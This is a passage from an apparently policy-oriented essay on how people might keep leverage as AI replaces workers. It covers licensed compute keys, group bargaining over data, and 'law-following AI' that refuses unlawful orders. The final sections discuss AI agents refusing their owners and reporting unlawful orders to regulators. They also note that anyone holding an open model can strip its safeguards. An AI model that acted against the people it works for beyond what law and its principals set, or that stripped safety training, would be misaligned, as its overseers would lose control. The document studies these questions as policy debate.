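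But key holders would face the same problem as strikers. If some of them withheld computing power, the rent on the remaining supply would rise, giving everyone else a good reason to keep leasing. People who lived on the rent could not hold out for long. They would probably need something like a union, with savings to support its members and leaders who could negotiate. They would also need to agree on what they wanted, which is harder for a whole country than for the staff of one company.

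Keeping the keys would be even harder. A government could cancel them in an emergency, and a company that physically holds the chips might bypass the locks or move its work abroad. If new chips increased total computing power tenfold and the government issued no keys for them, the citizens' half would shrink to a twentieth. The locks could also give a hacker or a hostile government a way to shut down hospitals. This proposal comes closest to replacing the leverage that workers lose, but no country has tried it, and the government whose support it needs could also repeal it.

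### Bargaining over data

People also supply AI companies with data, including articles, photographs, research and records of how they use AI. One person's data is worth little. If an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue shared a tenth of it among 250 million people, each would get $20 a year, so no one acting alone could win a concession by threatening to withhold their data.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want people to bargain over their data as groups. Journalists, scientists or patients would pool their data under an organisation they trusted and block companies from collecting it by other routes. Researchers would estimate how much the data improved a model, so that the group could judge an offer. The organisation would negotiate payment, reporting and limits on use. For example,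 a group of photographers might refuse to license its pictures for face recognition.

A group is necessary because information costs almost nothing to copy. When many sellers compete, its price falls towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever has the computers and money to exploit it. Buyers also find it hard to value information before they see it, and once they have seen it, they may no longer need to pay.

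At least in the United States, the law hinders collective bargaining over data. Antitrust law exempts employees' unions, but it generally treats freelancers or publishers who agree on a price as a cartel. Vincent and his co-authors ask regulators to declare that groups bargaining over data are legal, and note that states may be able to authorise some of them. They acknowledge that such groups could themselves become unhealthy cartels. High prices for data might also help the richest AI companies, because small rivals could not afford to pay them. One of their suggestions, letting everyone except the market leaders use some of the data freely, would reduce that risk. Copyright law could also limit bargaining, because if courts allow companies to train on published work without permission, authors can withhold only what they have not published.

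A more basic objection is that AI companies may need people's data less and less. They already have copies of much of what people have put online, and a boycott can't take those back. They also train models on AI-generated (synthetic) data and on problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. Other researchers soon found that mixing in the original human data largely prevents this, and companies have kept that data, so the finding doesn't give people much leverage.

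Some data will be harder to replace. A model cannot work out yesterday's council vote or a patient's test results from old text. Vincent also points to the data that companies need for evaluation. Before a hospital lets AI diagnose patients, it needs confirmed cases that the model has never seen, and doctors or patients could withhold those. Full automation would weaken even this leverage as machines gathered more facts and ran more tests themselves. Companies might still want to know what people like and how their bodies respond to treatment, mainly to sell them things.

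### AI that refuses

Employees restrain owners partly by refusing orders, and companies could build AI that sometimes does the same. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call AI that refuses to break the law "law-following AI". Hendrycks and his co-authors propose similar duties. An AI agent must take reasonable care not to cause the kinds of harm the law forbids, must not lie, and must be loyal to the person it works for. Courts often consider what a human offender intended, but a machine's intent is hard to establish, so the AI would have to avoid the forbidden act whatever its intent.

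This could prevent some serious abuses. If an owner wanted to falsify accounts or spy illegally on a rival, an AI workforce with these duties might be more reliable than people, since every copy would refuse and none would depend on a salary that the owner could take away.

AI that refuses only illegal orders would still carry out harmful legal ones. Project Maven was lawful, and in many countries it is legal to sell face-recognition software to a government that jails its critics. An AI bus driver that followed the law in Montgomery in 1955 would have enforced segregation. If owners gained more influence over legislation, they could also change what their machines would refuse to do. AI with broader moral rules could refuse more, but its developer's moral views would then limit what everyone else could do with it. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject AI that refuses whenever something might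 cause harm or offence.

The refusal also depends on training that can be undone. A company that trains its own models can retrain them, and anyone with a copy of an open model can remove its safeguards. Governments would therefore have to require the duties and send inspectors to test whether models follow them. But governments may not want AI that could refuse their own orders. The US government blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits on how its AI could be used.

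Even if AI agents reliably refused unlawful orders, outsiders might never learn that the orders had been given. Frances Haugen could tell journalists what she had seen at Facebook, whereas an AI agent with a duty of loyalty would normally keep its owner's secrets. A law could require the agent to report unlawful orders to a regulator, which would replace some of the witnesses a corporation loses when it automates. But a government could use the same channel to watch companies, newspapers and opposition parties that ran on AI, so the effect of such a law would depend heavily on who received the reports.
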